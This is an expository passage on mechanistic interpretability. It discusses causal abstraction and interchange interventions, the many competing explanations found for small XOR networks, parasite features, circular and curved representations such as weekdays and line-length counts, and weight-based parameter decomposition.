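Both inputs originally give "yes". If we make the same swap in the algorithm, it compares a matching pair with a non-matching one, so its answer changes to "no". The network's answer also changes to "no". If we instead treated the first and third neurons as the variable for the first pair, copying those two from B would leave the network's answer at "yes", but the algorithm's answer would still be "no". Interventions can therefore rule out some ways of grouping neurons.

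An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree for every such swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for interpretability. The strictest form of the theory requires a true partition of the network's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that each variable of the algorithm has its own cell, and one further cell holds the network variables left over.

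In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely match an algorithm's variables this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on this task found no such groups. They found the variables only after rotating the layer's axes with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes give the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

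### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, partly because one neuron can be interpreted as several different gates. If a neuron's activations for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, it computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5.

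They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such alignments, some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons.

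These totals exaggerate the disagreement because they count circuits separately even when the circuits share most of their connections. Large language models also differ greatly from networks with a few neurons. But two different algorithms passed the same test on the same network, and that result doesn't depend on how anyone counts circuits.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Their answer is reasonable for an engineer, but accepting it means giving up the idea that interventions reveal the one set of units the network uses.

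### What a flexible map can do

Rotations are only one way to map a layer's state to an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs never produce the same state, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm.

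The basic reason is that if each input produces a different state, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the state. It can then compute the algorithm's variables and, after a swap, produce a state that leads to the required output, so researchers attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that much of this also happens in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations aligned the algorithm's variables well with early layers but much less well with the third layer. Flexible maps aligned them almost perfectly with every layer, so where the variables seemed to be depended on the kind of map. Flexible maps also achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

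In a language task, the model read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it away, and had to work out who received it. The maps reached 100 per cent on this task with models that had random weights. However, they did poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so they had partly memorised their examples.

An obvious solution is to restrict the maps, but each restriction assumes something about how the network stores information.

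| Maps allowed | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|
| None, so neurons stay as they are | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotations | Each variable has its own directions |
| Any reversible function | A variable can take any form |

The choice of allowed maps is therefore part of the criterion for dividing up the representation. Interventions cannot justify that choice without circularity, because their results depend on it. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes when their largest probe learned random tags almost as well as real parts of speech. Sutter and colleagues did find that the success of linear maps followed one model's progress on the language task more closely than that of flexible maps, which succeeded even before the model had learned anything. They consider this an intuitive reason to prefer linear maps, but could not turn it into a formal argument.

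### Linear maps can mislead too

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that even linear maps can make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything later. Suppose the neuron's activation is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a second coordinate makes the next verb plural when it is positive. A sentence about a man is at (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about a woman is at (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb.

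Suppose an experimenter makes a swap along the diagonal between the two axes. The first sentence moves one unit in each coordinate, to (0, 0.5), and its verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although nothing in the model connects gender to that choice. The diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

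Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real models using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One was a variable for "carry the one" in Llama 3.1 8B. The model adds 27 and 64 to get 91. Copying in the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer to 81, and such swaps often worked. But when they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model still answered 98.8 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 99.1 per cent before.

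The two dimensions can thus control the answer, but the model can add almost as well without them. This evidence against the supposed variable is strong but not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It is a good reason to test removal as well as swapping, as Arora and colleagues did when they measured the completeness of their circuits.

### Days of the week on a circle

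These methods usually look for variables with a few separate values. Some quantities repeat in a cycle or vary continuously, and networks sometimes represent them on curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder directions by similarity and found groups in which days of the week and months of the year lay in order around a circle.

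To decide whether such a circle is one feature or several, Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle can't be split into parts of either kind. The layer with four coloured shapes can be split into colour and shape or into *u* and *v*, so the definition doesn't determine which split is right. Real data fit these conditions only approximately, so they measured how close each group came to being irreducible.

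Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They changed a day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the layer's state with its average. For example, moving Monday to Thursday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this intervention changed the output almost as much as replacing the layer's entire state.

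The circle carries information that affects the answer, but the model might not do its arithmetic by moving around it. GPT-2 has a similar circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues from the same year in which a model represents cyclic concepts on a circle but doesn't calculate with it.

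Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late" on a day moved its representation towards the next day, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size.

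Steering the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

Sentences that were ambiguous between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Their representations usually stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre. Steering in an early layer made the output change in steps, with little effect near each day and a rapid change in between. Steering near the output produced a smoother change, as other researchers had found, but the model then has few layers left to turn a gradual change into a step.

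For weekdays, then, the evidence fits seven separate states better than a continuous circle. The researchers drew a curve through seven points, and the model seems to make little use of the curve between them. But there are only seven days, so a quantity with many more values is a better test.

### Character counts on a curve

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict when a line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not, so the model needs to know the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

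They averaged the model's internal states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The curve is a compromise between 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too many dimensions, and a single straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average state for the original count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions altered where the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions considerably worsened its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions.

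An automatically extracted dictionary represented the same curve with ten features. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between about 45 and 65. Most counts activated two neighbouring features, and their relative strengths gave a more precise position. Together, the features reconstructed the averages well, with slight kinks.

The number of pieces can depend on the method, as when an autoencoder has to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. If two latents can be active at once, three evenly spaced directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. If only one can be active, some points will always be reconstructed inexactly. With *k* evenly spaced directions, the largest error is sin(180°/*k*), which is 0.31 for 10 directions, 0.16 for 20 and 0.08 for 40. The circle has no natural number of pieces, so the number depends on how much sparsity and accuracy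 the researcher wants.

In the counting study, Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of features in dictionaries of different sizes, though some features split according to the line width. The features are therefore not arbitrary, but their number depends partly on the dictionary.

### Is the curve the better unit?

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that sparse autoencoders "shatter" curves and hide what the pieces have in common. In its example, words with endings similar to "-ore" lie along a curve from perfect rhymes, such as "door", to poor ones, such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder represented this curve with 23 latents. The labels for these latents described things such as words that begin with "Mor", the word "correlation" and triangles in geometry, but none mentioned rhyme.

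Goodfire also trained a small network to predict images of a car driving through a valley. The network's states for different positions of the car lay on a curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted images, whereas steering in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images or made the car jump. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the network's predictions. But the straight path passes through states outside the network's normal range, so its failure doesn't show that the curve is the only good description of the normal states.

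A curve can also make a computation easier to describe. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rotate one of the curves for character count and line width so that it lines up with the other when the end of the line is near. Describing this with individual features would require listing many interactions between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax."

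But researchers need to know what varies along a curve before they can describe it this way. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking without a dictionary and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from the features a dictionary extracted. They regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and find the features more useful for discovery and the curve more useful for understanding the computation.

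The curve also depends on which inputs researchers include. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300. A curve fitted to a convenient range may therefore describe little of the rest of the representation, just as a dictionary trained on one body of text may not suit another.

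### Dividing the weights

Some researchers divide a network's weights instead of its activations. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others developed parameter decomposition methods, which write the weights as a sum of pieces. Each piece should be simple, and the network should need as few pieces as possible for any one input. Braun and colleagues first tried this on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026.

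The network for comparing pairs shows how such a method works. We can write its first-layer weights as *P* + *Q*, where *P* contains the weights for the first pair and *Q* those for the second. If the first pair matches, *P* contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the answer. Each piece has rank 1, so it measures one quantity in the input and writes the result along one direction.

A piece of the weights can also act on a whole curve. For example, a matrix that rotates the circle of weekdays by two days is a single piece of rank 2, no matter how many latents a sparse autoencoder would use to represent the circle.

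But researchers still have to balance the requirements. Suppose half of the first pairs match and, independently, half of the second pairs do. We can keep *P* and *Q* separate or treat them as one piece.

| Division of the weights | Pieces needed per input, on average | Total rank needed per input, on average |
|---|---|---|
| *P* and *Q* separate | 1 | 1 |
| *P* and *Q* together | 0.75 | 1.5 |

If we want only a few pieces, it is better to combine them even though they do separate jobs, unless simplicity matters enough to keep them apart. Feature absorption involves a similar trade-off, where sparsity favoured a single latent for two features that occurred together.

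### Do features have to be computational primitives?

All these methods assume that the aim is to find the network's computational primitives, the basic steps of its algorithm. But a feature can be useful without being a computational primitive. Software engineers often divide a program's possible inputs into classes that they expect the program to handle the same way, then test each class. The classes don't have to correspond to variables in the code.

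A network that names the four coloured shapes might have only two variables, colour and shape. A researcher could still explain it using four features, one per object, and check how the network behaves for each. If there are few enough inputs, the researcher could even describe each one separately. All three descriptions can be accurate for the inputs tested. The two-variable description is more useful for predicting what happens when a new shape appears, while the longer ones may be easier to check. For facts that a network has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays, a list may be the shortest description.

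Finding the primitives can be difficult even in a tiny network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again at zero after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. They checked every input and showed that one layer in effect multiplied sines and cosines. Researchers later hypothesized that the layer did this with approximate squares, since *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4. Later experiments showed that it was approximating an integral instead. The first account was correct about the result but left open how the layer produced it.

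### Ranking explanations

Even if several explanations fit the results of an intervention, some may be better than others. One way to compare them is by faithfulness, or how accurately they reflect what the network does. An alignment is less convincing if it works equally well on random weights, fails on new names, or uses dimensions the model doesn't need. These tests count against many of the flexible maps and the supposed variable for carrying. Researchers with different theories could agree to the tests in advance.

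Simplicity is harder to apply. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that using one more neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. An explanation that is both simpler and more faithful than another is preferable regardless of which quality matters more. But among the best remaining explanations, one may be simpler and another more faithful, and the choice then depends on how much importance we give each quality.

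As with kinship terms, what counts as simple also depends on which variables are basic. Geiger and colleagues compare the original algorithm for the pairs with another whose variables are "the first pair matches" and "the answer is yes". Anyone who knows the values of both can work out whether the second pair matches, just as a speaker with the words "red" and "matched" can define "circle". If we allow a suitable change of variables, either algorithm is a causal abstraction of the other. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of implementing an algorithm, but not as enough for a good explanation.

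They argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. Suppose the network learns to tell whether two arrows point the same way. If it has a separate variable for whether the second pair matches, and the arrows set that variable correctly, it should be able to compare a pair of arrows with a pair of shapes without further training. The other algorithm gives no reason to expect this, because it never computes separately whether the second pair matches. An experiment with arrows could therefore favour one algorithm over the other, even though both fit every answer the network has given so far.
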